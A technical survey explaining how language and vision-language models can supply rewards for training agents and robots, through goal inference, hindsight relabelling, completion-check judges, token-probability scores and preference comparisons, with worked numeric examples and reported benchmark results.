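Suppose a kitchen robot turns a cup upside down. The model gives "turn the cup upside down" a prior of 0.001 and "pick up the cup" a prior of 0.2. The trajectory is 50 times as probable under the rare goal as under the common one. The odds for the rare goal are 50 × 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. The model therefore ranks "pick up the cup" higher, although the robot's behaviour is strong evidence against it.

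The harm done by the model's prior over instructions depends on how the engineer uses the score. If training involves a single instruction and the reward is a log-likelihood given once at the end, the prior adds the same constant to every trajectory's reward and leaves their order unchanged. If the agent receives the score at every step, a rare instruction adds a large negative reward each time, and the agent may learn to end its attempts early. When training involves several instructions, a failed attempt at a common goal can receive a higher reward than a success at a rare one. If the model has to name the goal itself, the prior can lead it to name the wrong one.

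One correction is to divide by the prior, which in logarithms is a subtraction:

log P(g | τ) − log P(g) = log P(τ | g) − log P(τ)

For the cup, this restores the odds of 50 to 1. An engineer can estimate P(g) by scoring the instruction with the same prompt and no frames, or by averaging its probability over many unrelated trajectories. The correction also removes the advantage of short or familiar wording. But the probabilities of rare sentences are hard to estimate, and any error carries over into the reward. If the estimate were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the odds for the rare goal would be 500 to 1.

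Another correction is to compare goals within a fixed set. The program scores every instruction the agent might have received and rescales the probabilities to add up to one, so paraphrases and irrelevant instructions no longer take a share. This works well when the instructions differ only by one equally common word, such as "blue" and "green", because their priors nearly cancel, but it does not remove a real difference in priors. With the two cup instructions as the whole set, the rare goal would still get only 20%, compared with 98% if the program divided by the priors first.

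### A similar correction for single actions

Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, tested a similar ratio in training, using it to decide which of an agent's actions deserved credit for the result. The agent is a language model, so it can give a probability for any action it took. After an attempt ends, the program computes each action's probability with the final observation added to the record, then divides it by the action's probability without that observation.

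For an agent on a shopping site, starting with a search is nearly always sensible, so its probability might be 0.90 without the outcome and 0.92 with it, a ratio of 1.02. The probability of choosing a particular colour might rise from 0.2 to 0.6, a ratio of 3. The choice of colour has the higher ratio because the outcome is more informative about it, even though the search is still more probable given the outcome.

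RELACE rescales the ratios so that they average one within the trajectory, and limits extreme values. It multiplies the trajectory's discounted final reward by each ratio to get a value for each action, then compares that value with those of other actions taken from the same state. The environment still supplies the reward, so if the final reward is zero, every action in the trajectory has a value of zero.

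Chakrabarti and Indurthi tried several versions on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters:

| How the method values an action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Discounted final reward only | 73.83% |
| Reward × probability given the outcome | 75.78% |
| Reward × ratio of the two probabilities | 79.43% |

The order of the results supports the division, but the gaps are small given how noisy the training is. The reported standard deviations are 2.3 points for the first row and 2.7 for the last, and the first figure comes from another paper. The ratio also had to apply to every action being compared. When Chakrabarti and Indurthi weighted only one side of the comparison, success peaked at about 61%. They caution that the ratio measures how relevant an action was to the outcome, which does not establish that the action caused it.

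### Choosing a new goal for a failed attempt

Goal prediction can also supply training data. The agent that left the red ball beside the green box failed its instruction, but it did carry out "put the red ball next to the green box". If the program replaces the original instruction with this one, the failure becomes a successful example. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this technique, called hindsight relabelling, in 2017 for goals that are states, such as the position of an object, where the new goal is the state the agent reached. When goals are sentences, the program has to work out which sentence the trajectory fulfilled.

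Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, derived a rule for choosing. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers the reward that the agent was pursuing. They assume that each task ψ has a known reward function r_ψ, and that an agent pursuing the task produces trajectories with a probability that grows exponentially with their total reward. The probability of assigning task ψ to trajectory τ is then

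q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) · exp( Σₜ r_ψ(sₜ, aₜ) − log Z(ψ) )

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and p(ψ) is the prior over tasks. Z(ψ) adds up the exponentiated reward of every possible trajectory, weighted by how probable the environment dynamics make it. It is large for a task that is easy or that pays generously.

Without Z, the program would assign most trajectories to the easiest task. Suppose only two trajectories are possible, the environment makes them equally likely, and the tasks have equal priors:

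| | Reward, task 1 | Reward, task 2 | Task 1 after subtracting log Z | Task 2 after subtracting log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 10 | 1 | 0.57 | −2.36 |
| Trajectory B | 8 | 4 | −1.43 | 0.64 |

Based on reward alone, both trajectories belong to task 1. After the correction, A belongs to task 1 with 95% probability and B belongs to task 2 with 89% probability. B's assignment changes because rewards are generally higher on task 1, so B's reward is low by the standards of that task but high by the standards of task 2.

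Eysenbach and colleagues prove that relabelling in this way never takes the data further from what an ideal agent would produce, and that it changes nothing once the agent is optimal. Their rule corrects for difficulty and scale but keeps the prior. Keeping the prior makes sense if it reflects the mix of tasks that users will ask for, and a designer can set it to do so. A language model's prior may not match that mix. The proof also requires knowing every task's reward function, but people usually consult a language model because they don't have one.

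### Labels from a vision-language model

*Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) used the vision-language model Flamingo to write the new instructions. The agent moved through a simulated house and had learned from human examples how to lift things. The researchers had removed every example that mentioned the ten test objects, so the agent had not learned what "plane" or "banana" meant.

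They let the agent lift objects about 10,000 times under the instruction "Lift an object". They gave Flamingo the last image of each attempt with the question "What is this object?" and used its answer to write a new instruction for that attempt, such as "Lift a banana". They then trained the agent to imitate its own attempts, given the new instructions. Its success at lifting a named object rose from 7.1% to 64.4%. When all the new instructions were correct, it reached 97.9%.

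The agent learned different tasks from the same attempts, depending on what Flamingo was asked about them. In an experiment with five objects in five colours, Flamingo labelled the attempts once by name and once by colour. Success rose from 19.6% to 83.0% on names and from 18.4% to 80.6% on colours. When Sumers and colleagues asked whether the object was food or a toy, Flamingo often called the pretend food a toy, which was a reasonable reading of the picture but not the intended one. Performance reached only 60.8%, and rose to about 85% after they added labelled example images to the prompt.

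More accurate labels did not always help. In the test with ten objects, 54.7% of Flamingo's labels contained the right name when the prompt had no examples. With 32 examples, 77.2% did, but the agent trained on these labels succeeded only 52.9% of the time. Without examples, most of Flamingo's mistakes were irrelevant phrases that matched no instruction in the test and did little harm. With examples, it tended to give one of the ten names in uncertain cases, sometimes naming an object in the background. The agent trained on these labels learned to lift a car when told to lift a plane.

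The harm therefore depended on precision, meaning how often a label that named one of the ten objects named the right one. A labelling model does better to leave out an attempt than to guess. When Sumers and colleagues discarded the half of the labels in which Flamingo was least confident, success rose from 52.9% to 78.6% with the example-based labels and from 64.4% to 66.1% with the others.

### Relabelling for web agents

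Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *BAGEL*, used relabelling to teach language-model agents about unfamiliar websites and software tools. Such an agent understands "book a flight for 3 December", but may not know whether a date box accepts typing or needs clicks on a calendar. In its main form for websites, BAGEL works in a loop:

1. The agent explores without an instruction.
2. A labeller reads the whole trajectory and writes an instruction for it.
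3. A filter decides whether the trajectory fulfils the instruction. If so, the program stores the pair as a demonstration.
4. Otherwise the agent attempts the new instruction, and the labeller describes the result, for up to five rounds.

The same language model performs every role, with different prompts. When the agent later receives a real instruction, the program finds stored demonstrations with similar instructions and adds them to the prompt.

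On ten difficult tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small web pages, the average score rose from 46.8 to 61.0. Labelling and filtering the explored trajectories without the repeated attempts gave 53.0. Much of the benefit came from better knowledge of how the pages react. On a date-picking task, for example, invalid actions per attempt fell from 1.3 to 0.1. But relabelling can only cover what exploration reaches. All the flight-booking demonstrations were for December, while the test covered dates throughout the year.

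Long attempts are harder to explore because most sequences of clicks on a real site accomplish nothing useful. *NNetNav* (2024) deals with this by labelling attempts while they are in progress. A complicated instruction usually breaks down into simpler ones, so a useful attempt should complete a meaningful subtask partway through. If the labeller cannot name one, the program abandons the attempt. Murty, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small, openly available language model, on 10,000 demonstrations it had generated this way. It then succeeded on over 16% of tasks in the WebArena benchmark and 35% in WebVoyager, gains of 15 and 31 percentage points over the same model before this training.

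### Recognisable but unachieved goals

A goal can be easy to recognise in an attempt that does not achieve it. Suppose the gridworld agent carries the red ball towards the blue box and drops it one tile short. "Put the red ball next to the blue box" is still the best explanation of what it did, so a model that infers the goal would correctly give that instruction a high probability. But the reward should depend on whether the ball is next to the box.

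This leaves little reward for finishing. Suppose there are eight possible instructions, each with a probability of 0.125 at the start. The true one has a probability of 0.90 after the near miss and 0.95 after a success, so about 97% of the gain in log-likelihood comes before the agent finishes. If the program instead gives the probability itself as the reward at the end of the attempt, discounted by 0.99 per step, an agent that needs six more steps to finish gets slightly more reward by stopping short. Lubana and colleagues did not test this, because none of their altered trajectories heads for the right goal and stops just before reaching it.

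Goal prediction can also give too little reward for a complete success, because goals compete for probability even though an agent can achieve several at once. If the red ball ends up between the blue box and the green one, both versions of the instruction are true, but each may receive only about half the probability. Similarly, Sumers and colleagues point out that "lift a banana" and "lift something yellow" can describe the same attempt.

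Relabelling also has the near-miss problem. A model asked to describe a failed attempt may name what the agent was trying to do instead of what it did, and the program would then store the failure as a successful example. Sumers and colleagues mostly avoided this by discarding the 3% of attempts in which the agent lifted nothing, so Flamingo only had to name the object lifted in the rest. Web tasks have no such simple test. BAGEL's filter missed some false demonstrations, and when Murty and colleagues removed by hand those that did not achieve their instructions, the average score on the ten web tasks rose by another seven points.

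The remedy is to check separately whether the agent finished. This check needs the instruction and has to test for the required result, such as two objects on adjacent tiles. Goal prediction can be used to suggest an instruction or give the agent partial reward.

### Relabelling with a completion check

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into robot training. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Xu and colleagues train a VLA with GRPO, which, like the algorithm used for CM2, reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. If all the attempts in a group fail, they score the same, and the model learns nothing from them.

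For each group of eight with an average reward below 0.8, their method takes these steps:

1. It picks one failed attempt at random and gives a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene.
2. The model answers "Nothing" if the robot did not touch an object. Otherwise it writes a short instruction that describes what the robot did.
3. In a separate query about each of the eight attempts, the model judges whether the robot completed the new instruction. Success earns 1, failure 0 and "unsure" 0.5.
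4. The policy trains on the original instruction with its original reward, and on the new instruction with the model's verdicts.

All eight attempts share the new instruction because GRPO compares rewards within a group. However, the robot chose its actions in response to the old instruction. The exact correction for this takes the ratio of each action's probabilities under the two instructions and multiplies the ratios over all the steps so far, but in long attempts the product shrinks almost to zero. Its median was about 2 × 10⁻¹². Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which had a median of 0.94, and accept a small bias.

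In simulated tasks whose instructions differed from those in the robot's earlier training, the method matched GRPO's final performance after 6 rounds of training, while GRPO took about 30. The method could learn from 70–80% of the groups, compared with 20–40% for GRPO. On "close the microwave", where the untrained policy never succeeded, GRPO's success rate stayed at zero, while the method's reached 60% within 60 rounds. The policy had learned from its failures under other instructions, such as "put the mug inside the microwave".

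Xu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to put a green container in a bowl. At first it never succeeded, and it often grabbed a roll of tape whatever the instruction was. After 160 attempts it succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 22% when trained with GRPO. This was a single task, but their method also did better in simulation with three different VLAs.

The match between label and behaviour mattered. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups and kept everything else the same, success on the microwave task fell from 94% to zero. Neither random rewards nor judging the attempts again under the original instruction helped much. Removing any one of the list of objects, the "Nothing" option and the "unsure" option made the method less effective. These two options let the model decline to judge, as the filter on uncertain labels did for Sumers and colleagues.

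They also compared their method with one that imitates every relabelled attempt. After 20 rounds, the imitation method had a success rate of 1.5%, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for theirs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the completion check, because the imitation method also learns in a different way.

The check is also not independent of the label, since the same model provides both. If the model mistakenly identifies the gripper as closed around a mug, it may write "pick up the mug" and then confirm that the robot did so. To try to prevent this, Xu and colleagues use the labelling prompt to ask for visible signs of contact, such as the object moving or its shadow changing. They also limit how much the relabelled attempts can influence each update. The simulator or a person always provided the reward for the original instruction, so the model's mistakes could distort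 what the robot learned from its failures but could not change that reward.

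## Asking whether the task was done

The completion check that Xu and colleagues added to their robot training is the most direct way to use a judge. The model receives the instruction and a record of the attempt, and answers whether the agent did what the instruction required. An attempt that clearly aims at the goal but stops short of it should fail, because the question is about the result. An engineer must choose the form of the answer and which parts of the trajectory the model receives, and both choices can greatly change the same model's accuracy.

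### Forms of answer

The answer can take one of four forms:

- With a yes or no, the program gives a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole attempt.
- With a preference, the model picks the better of two trajectories, and a separate network learns a reward from many such choices.
- With a written score, the model writes a number, such as the percentage of the task that the agent has completed.
- With a token probability, the model writes nothing, and the program reads how probable a particular answer, such as "True", would be as the next word.

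Suppose the gridworld agent drops the red ball one tile short of the blue box. A correct yes-or-no judge gives it 0, the same as an agent that never moved. A judge comparing the two would prefer it to the idle agent, a judge asked for a score might write 80%, and the probability of "True" might rise from 0.01 to 0.2. These last three forms of judgment can guide an agent that has not yet succeeded, but they can also reward it for almost finishing.

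The best-known method that uses written scores is Generative Value Learning, or GVL. It asks the model for a progress value for each frame of a video, and shuffles the frames so that the model cannot simply write a rising series of numbers. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, point out that GVL works well with proprietary models such as Gemini and badly with openly available ones. They suspect that the open models understand the videos well enough but are poor at following the required format and producing accurate numbers.

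### The probability of "True"

TOPReward avoids written numbers. Its prompt consists of the video, a statement that the video shows a robot trajectory that completes the task, with the instruction filled in, and a request to decide whether the statement is true. The prompt ends with "The answer is:", and the program reads the probability of "True" as the next word. The reward at step t is

r_t = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction)

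Chen and colleagues chose "True" because, of the words they compared, its probability differed most between successful and failed trajectories. The method needs no training, but choosing the word relied on labelled examples.

To follow progress through an attempt, the program repeats the query on longer and longer opening portions of the video, called prefixes. Suppose the probability of "True" is 0.001 at the start, 0.01 halfway through and 0.9 at the end. The rewards are then −6.9, −4.6 and −0.1. For charts and for comparison with annotated progress, Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards within each attempt:

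s_t = (r_t − min r) / (max r − min r + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The three rewards become 0, 0.34 and 1.

The rescaled score cannot serve as reward while the agent is acting, because the minimum and maximum are only available once the attempt is over. It can also make a failed attempt look successful. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and the agent then gives up, the rescaled score still ends at 1. The raw score can be used during the attempt because it depends only on the frames so far, and it stays low when the model detects no sign of completion. Computing it takes one pass through the model for every prefix.

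### Measuring whether scores rise in order

Chen and colleagues' main measure is value-order correlation (VOC), the Spearman rank correlation between the order of the frames in time and the order of their scores. VOC is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before it, and −1 if every frame scores lower. If five successive frames score 0.1, 0.2, 0.15, 0.6 and 0.9, only the second and third are out of order, and the VOC is 0.9.

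They computed VOC on successful demonstrations from 33 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of academic robot recordings, and from their own ManiRewardBench, where this test covered 497 attempts at 113 tasks. They used Robometer, a model trained specifically to judge robots, as a comparison.

| Method | Model | VOC, Open X-Embodiment | VOC, ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL (written scores) | Molmo2-8B | −0.019 | −0.003 |
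| GVL | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.316 |
| GVL | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.572 | – |
| TOPReward (token probability) | Molmo2-8B | 0.525 | 0.619 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.874 | 0.942 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.890 | 0.864 |
| TOPReward | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.430 | – |
| Robometer | 4B | 0.838 | 0.858 |

The two open models tested with both methods did far better with token probabilities. This fits the idea that they struggle with numbers, but the order of the frames may also explain part of the difference. GVL shuffles the frames, while TOPReward supplies them in order, which makes the task easier and lets the model use the length of the video as a further clue.

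Gemini did better with written scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is the chat template, the formatting that presents a prompt as a user's message and the reply as an assistant's. Gemini's interface requires one, whereas they gave the open models plain text. When they added a chat template for the open models, average VOC on three of the robot collections fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. The question itself had not changed, so an engineer who uses token probabilities has to test the prompt's format as well as its wording.

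### Does the score depend on the instruction?

A judge can get a high VOC without taking the instruction into account. A program that just returned the frame number, ignoring the instruction and the pictures, would score a perfect 1 on every successful demonstration. A judge that scored how active the robot was would also get a 1 if that activity rose steadily.

Chen and colleagues therefore built an instruction-sensitivity matrix by scoring each complete video from a set of 20 tasks under all 20 instructions. Each row is a video and each column an instruction, so the correct pairs lie on the diagonal. They rescaled the rows and columns repeatedly until each summed to 1 (Sinkhorn normalisation), then averaged the diagonal entries. A judge whose scores did not depend on the instruction would get 0.05. TOPReward got 0.420 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.376 with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. Robometer got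 0.149, although its VOC was close to TOPReward's.

The rescaling makes the test more lenient than training would be. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities to two gridworld videos:

| | "…next to the blue box" | "…next to the green box" |
|---|---|---|
| Ball ends beside the blue box | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Ball ends beside the green box | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The judge gives the wrong instruction a higher score for the second video. After rescaling, however, both diagonal entries are 0.63, above the 0.5 expected by chance, because rescaling corrects for the judge's general tendency to score "blue" higher. Training an agent on the raw scores would not include this correction.

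Chen and colleagues also report raw scores for 150 successful attempts. The average was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task. These are the logarithms of probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The difference is large, but a typical success still scores well below 50%, so an engineer who accepted only attempts rated above 50% could reject many successes.

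The wrong instructions came from other tasks, many of which presumably involved different objects. A judge could reject these instructions by checking which objects were in view, without following what the robot did to them. Computing VOC under wrong instructions would be a useful test. If the scores still rose steadily, much of the apparent progress would reflect elapsed time.

Chen and colleagues also tried scoring the probability of the whole instruction, as Lubana and colleagues did in FoMo rewards. This worked less well than scoring "True", though they give no figures. Their explanation is that objects in the video make the matching words probable. If the instruction is to peel an apple, an apple on the table raises the probability of "apple" before the robot has touched it. This fits the FoMo results, in which a single foreign frame sometimes lowered the score far more than reversing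 the video did.

### From a score to a success label

Chen and colleagues used 150 successful and 129 failed attempts to test whether the method could recognise failure. They built a more elaborate score by putting two parts on a common scale and adding them. For the first part, they averaged the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" over the last three prefixes, then subtracted the same average over the first three. The second part comes from a separate yes-or-no question about the full video.

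Qwen3-VL-8B had a ROC-AUC of 0.939 and Qwen3-VL-32B had 0.965, compared with 0.930 for Robometer and 0.728 for GVL. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. With 279 attempts, the three highest figures each have a standard error of roughly 0.015, so the gap between Robometer and Qwen3-VL-8B could be due to chance.

Even when a judge ranks attempts well, the engineer still has to choose the score above which an attempt counts as a success. VLAW, a robot-training system discussed in the section on measuring errors, sets such a threshold on the judge's confidence. TOPReward uses the mean and spread of all the attempts under test to put its success scores on a common scale, so a program using these scores during training would have to estimate the mean and spread from earlier attempts.

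Chen and colleagues also used the raw score to improve imitation learning. For each of six tasks they recorded 50 demonstrations, some of them clumsy, and trained a robot policy to copy them. Each step had the weight

min( exp(0.2 · (r_t − r_(t−1))), 2 )

where r_(t−1) is the score at the previous prefix. If the probability of "True" rose tenfold, the step counted 1.58 times as much as a step with no change, and if it fell tenfold, 0.63 times. Over ten trials per task, with partial credit for completed subtasks, the policies scored 40.7 out of 60 in total, compared with 28.7 for ordinary imitation. They improved on all six tasks. However, the policies only copied recorded demonstrations and had no opportunity to search for behaviour that the judge overrated, so this is a milder test than reinforcement learning.

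### Which frames to include

Many judges receive only the final observation or a few frames, which can leave out the evidence they need. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) used a learned simulator to generate videos of what would happen if a robot followed a given policy, and GPT-4o to judge whether the robot succeeded. They call this method World-model-based Policy Evaluation.

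In an early version, GPT-4o received only the first and last frames. On recordings from LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, its accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% across four groups of tasks. It was lowest on tasks that tested spatial arrangements, followed by long tasks at 63%. Quevedo and colleagues report that accuracy was significantly higher when the model received frames from the whole video, but they don't give matching figures for the four groups. They also present the change as part of improving the prompt, so the extra frames may not explain all of the gain.

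Their final prompt told the model to disregard the identity of objects where necessary, because the videos had low resolution. If the task was to put a particular item in a basket, putting any item in the basket counted as success. This avoids rejecting a good attempt because of a blurry picture, but a policy trained on these verdicts would have little reason to pick up the right item. Quevedo and colleagues used the judge to evaluate policies, where this flaw does less harm, and they report very few false positives in their tests.

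Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, instead select a single frame and give the model something to compare it with. They tested this on a simulated faucet-turning task, using ten images of successes and ten of failures. In the failures, the robot arm was in nearly the same position as in a success, but the handle had not moved. Given the task description and one image, the model was right 42% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When it also received an image from before the task and an example of the finished state, it was right every time.

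The arm's position mattered too. In 20 further images, the arm was in an unusual position but did not block the view. The model correctly classified 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures. It therefore output "completed" for a fifth of the images in each group, so its answers contained no information about whether the faucet had turned.

Their method chooses frames that resemble the clear cases:

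1. At the start of an attempt, a video-generation model, adjusted using three to five expert recordings, turns the first image into a video of a successful attempt.
2. As the robot moves, a small network compares each observation with the later frames of that video. If no observation reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt earns no success reward and the program does not query the judge.
3. Otherwise, the program selects the most similar observation, called the key observation.
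4. GPT-5.5 receives the first image, the last frame of the generated video and the key observation, and answers 1 or 0.

Liu and colleagues compared key-observation selection with sending the judge the last frame of every attempt. On three tasks, selection led to more accurate verdicts and better policies with fewer queries. The method also gives the robot a bonus for following the generated video. When they removed the judge and kept only this bonus, the bonus could reward an arm that moved like the expert's without moving the object.

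But choosing the moment that looks most successful is risky. If a drawer closes and springs open again, the key observation may show it closed. And if the robot succeeds in a way that doesn't resemble the generated video, the attempt may never reach the judge. The prompts also contain a lot of human knowledge about near misses. For example, the prompt for pressing a button specifies that a partly pressed button does not count.

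### Combining text and images

A model that sees only a few frames of a trajectory can tell where things are but may miss how they moved. A table of positions over time records the movement, but the model then has to work out from numbers whether a robot's gripper touched a door handle, and may get this wrong. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both errors from a simulated door-opening task in which GPT-4o compared pairs of trajectories.

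In one pair, neither robot opened the door, and the model could not choose between them from the images. From the text, it detected that one gripper had moved more consistently towards the handle. In another pair, one robot had gripped the hinge side of the door. The model detected this from the images but rated the two attempts equal from the text. In a third pair, it judged from similar coordinates that both robots had succeeded, although the images showed that only one had.

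Wang and colleagues report that giving the model text and images together worked poorly, possibly because the combined input was too much for it to process. PRIMT instead has the model make separate judgements from the text and from the images. The images include the first and last frames, moments when the robot nearly stops, abrupt changes of movement, and boundaries between phases of the task. The program queries the model several times with each kind of input, varying the order of the two trajectories, and takes a majority vote. It calculates confidence from the model's stated confidence and the share of votes that agree.

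A set of weighted rules then combines the results. If the text and image judgements agree and at least one is confident, the program accepts the answer. If they conflict, it favours the images when the two trajectories look very different, and the text when one movement is much less smooth than the other. If neither judgement is confident, the program records no preference. Wang and colleagues tested the reasoning behind these rules on 200 pairs labelled by human experts. Image judgements generally became more accurate as the visual difference grew, and text judgements as the difference in smoothness grew. When the program simply chose the more confident judgement instead of using the rules, the trained robots did much worse on both tasks tested.

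### Comparing two attempts

PRIMT's output is a preference, which a program has to convert into reward. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. A network assigns a reward to every step, and the probability that trajectory A is better than trajectory B is

P(A better than B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two trajectories. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the judge's choices. Adding the same amount to both totals leaves the probability unchanged, so preferences can teach the network which attempt is better but cannot fix the point at which an attempt becomes a success.

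Comparisons can also fail early in training, when nearly all attempts are bad. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes two failed attempts at pressing a button. In one, the arm drifts upwards with large movements, and in the other it moves away to the left with smaller ones. The first ends closer to the button but the second is smoother, and the goal doesn't determine which is better.

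They call this query ambiguity. When GPT-4o-mini compared text descriptions of such attempts during training, its choices matched those of a hand-written reward only 58.2% of the time, and the robot did not learn the task. Tu and colleagues made two changes. One was to ask every question twice, the second time with the trajectories in reverse order, and discard the pair if the preference changed. Agreement rose to 64.8%. They also tried keeping these pairs as ties, but this made learning less efficient.

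The second change was to have the model write an imaginary trajectory that achieved the goal better, and to add it to the training data as the preferred example. Average agreement on the real pairs then rose to 72.3%. This was because the robot learned faster from the extra examples and so produced attempts that were easier to compare, not because the model had become a better judge. The approach depends on the imaginary trajectory being better than the real ones. Wang and colleagues found that it worked poorly early in training on more complex robot tasks, and attributed this to the difficulty of writing good trajectories as raw numbers.

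The choice of model matters as well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, tested ten models on pairs of single images from robot tasks, simple control problems and the game Minecraft, with 100 pairs per task. Gemini-2.0-Flash was right 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the task, and GPT-4.1-nano 60% to 81%. Gemma-3-12b was right 50% to 54% of the time, little better than guessing. CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text, was right for only 7% of the pairs in a drawer-opening task. Picking the wrong image that consistently would do more harm in training than guessing.

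Moderately accurate judgments can still be enough to train a successful agent. No model exceeded 73% accuracy on a task of carrying a glass of water, yet agents trained with VLM-AR3L succeeded every time in their best evaluations. The reward network can average out scattered errors over many pairs, but not a consistent mistake like CLIP's.

VLM-AR3L also compares an agent's current observation with one from a few steps earlier. A network trained on the judge's preferences gives +1 for clear progress, −1 for a clear setback and 0 if its prediction is uncertain or depends on the order of the images. This helps when no single state is the best one. In a test where the agent had to keep moving clockwise around a ring, the network that scored changes succeeded, while one that scored individual states failed because every position on the ring comes both before and after every other. On a Minecraft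 task of milking a cow, combining both kinds of score gave an average success rate of 95%, compared with 50% for an earlier method that scored only states. These averages come from three training runs with five test attempts each.

### Judges trained for the job

The judges described so far are general models used without further training, except for the small networks trained on their preferences. Robometer, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2026, is a vision-language model trained to judge robots. It takes a sample of frames from an attempt and scores progress and success separately. It learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories as well as from progress scores. It has four billion parameters, half as many as the smaller Qwen model in the TOPReward tests.

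In those tests, Robometer roughly matched the general models at ordering frames and detecting success but was much less sensitive to the instruction, possibly because a model can learn to predict progress in familiar kinds of robot video without relying much on the instruction. Chen and colleagues did not investigate the cause, and the 20 tasks may have differed from those Robometer was trained on.

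Other trained judges produce different outputs. RoboReward scores a whole attempt from 1 to 5, and was trained on robot trajectories with human success labels and progress scores. VLAC and Robo-Dopamine estimate how much progress a robot made between two frames and add up the estimates. Robo-Dopamine was trained on more than 3,400 hours of robot recordings.

Liu and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 12 simulated tasks with each of these four judges, and their key-observation method did best on all 12. They conclude that vision-language models are better suited to yes-or-no questions than to predicting precise rewards. The experiment does not isolate that difference, because their method also added the exploration bonus based on expert videos, while the other judges supplied the entire reward. For all judges except Robometer, the program queried the judge only after an attempt ended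 and gave every step the same reward, which removes much of the benefit of a detailed progress score. Robometer supplied rewards every two steps, but was paired with a different learning algorithm.

A little extra data may not be enough to adapt a trained judge. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Robo-Dopamine on three to five successful demonstrations of each task. This helped on some tasks, but the policy did worse at closing a door than with the original version. In their tests on a real robot arm, RoboReward had trouble distinguishing near misses from successes, and the policy's success rate did not improve reliably.

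### Choosing a method

A yes-or-no question is a good starting point when the finished state is easy to see and the agent succeeds at least occasionally. It requires one query per attempt and works with closed models, which can be worth paying for. In Liu and colleagues' method, using GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 as judges led to much better policies than using an open model with eight billion parameters. But when the researchers removed the exploration bonus, the verdicts were too sparse for the agent to learn efficiently.

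Token probabilities work well when an engineer can run an open model and control the exact prompt. They give partial reward at every step, and the engineer can raise the threshold for success if false positives become a problem. Written scores make more sense when the model is only available through a chat interface, as with Gemini, but the evidence that they work with smaller open models is poor.

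Preferences are useful when quality is a matter of degree, or when a task has no final state, as in the ring. The attempts being compared must differ in a way relevant to the goal, so it helps to add some good examples at the start and to discard any pair whose verdict changes when the two attempts are swapped. If the agent must also know when to stop, it needs a separate success check.

A trained judge such as Robometer is attractive when the robots and tasks resemble its training data, because a small model can run often and locally. Before relying on one, an engineer should give it the same video with several instructions that mention the same objects, since a judge with a high VOC could still fail this test.

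The choice of frames depends on the task. If the order of events matters, as in "visit the red box, then the blue one", the judge needs the whole sequence. If only the final arrangement matters, one clear image of it alongside an image of the starting state may be enough, provided the program also checks that the arrangement lasted until the end.

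## Testing whether the judge understands the environment

Even with the right frames and a clear question, a judge can misinterpret an attempt if it lacks information about how the environment works, such as that a key opens only doors of its own colour or that a robot's gripper must close before it can lift anything. An engineer can look for such gaps before training by testing the judge on attempts that the environment itself can label correctly.

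### How much understanding is enough

A judge understands an environment well enough to supply reward if it can tell apart the trajectories that the policy will produce. Suppose an accepted attempt earns a reward of 1, and let a(b) be the probability that the judge accepts an attempt of kind b. For every kind of failure f that the policy can reach, we need

γ^n(s) · a(s) > γ^n(f) · a(f)

where s is a success, n is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor. The number of steps matters because failing often takes less work than succeeding. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of successes, which take 20 steps, and 70% of near misses, which take 5. With γ = 0.99, a success earns 0.65 on average and a near miss 0.67. The judge accepts successes more often, but the policy still earns more by stopping short. If the policy also finds success hard to achieve reliably, the judge needs a wider margin.

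Judging an attempt takes less knowledge of the environment than acting well in it. A judge can check that the red ball is beside the blue box without knowing the shortest route to the ball. Judging also takes less knowledge than predicting every state, because a judge that knows nothing about doors can still label every attempt correctly in a room without them.

Whether a judge is good enough also depends on the policy. If the same agent moves on to a task with two rooms and a locked door, the gap in the judge's knowledge starts to matter. Such gaps also start to matter as the agent improves at a single task. Early in training, the judge may only have to distinguish agents that move the ball from agents that do nothing. Later, it has to distinguish balls dropped beside the box from balls dropped one tile short.

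### Is judging easier than acting?

One argument for using a weak actor as a judge comes from computational complexity theory. For many problems, checking a proposed solution takes far fewer steps than finding one. In the gridworld example, only two of the 16,807 five-action sequences succeed, but checking an attempt only requires comparing the positions of two objects. The judge can also see from the record of the attempt what "pick up" did, whereas the agent has to predict it before acting.

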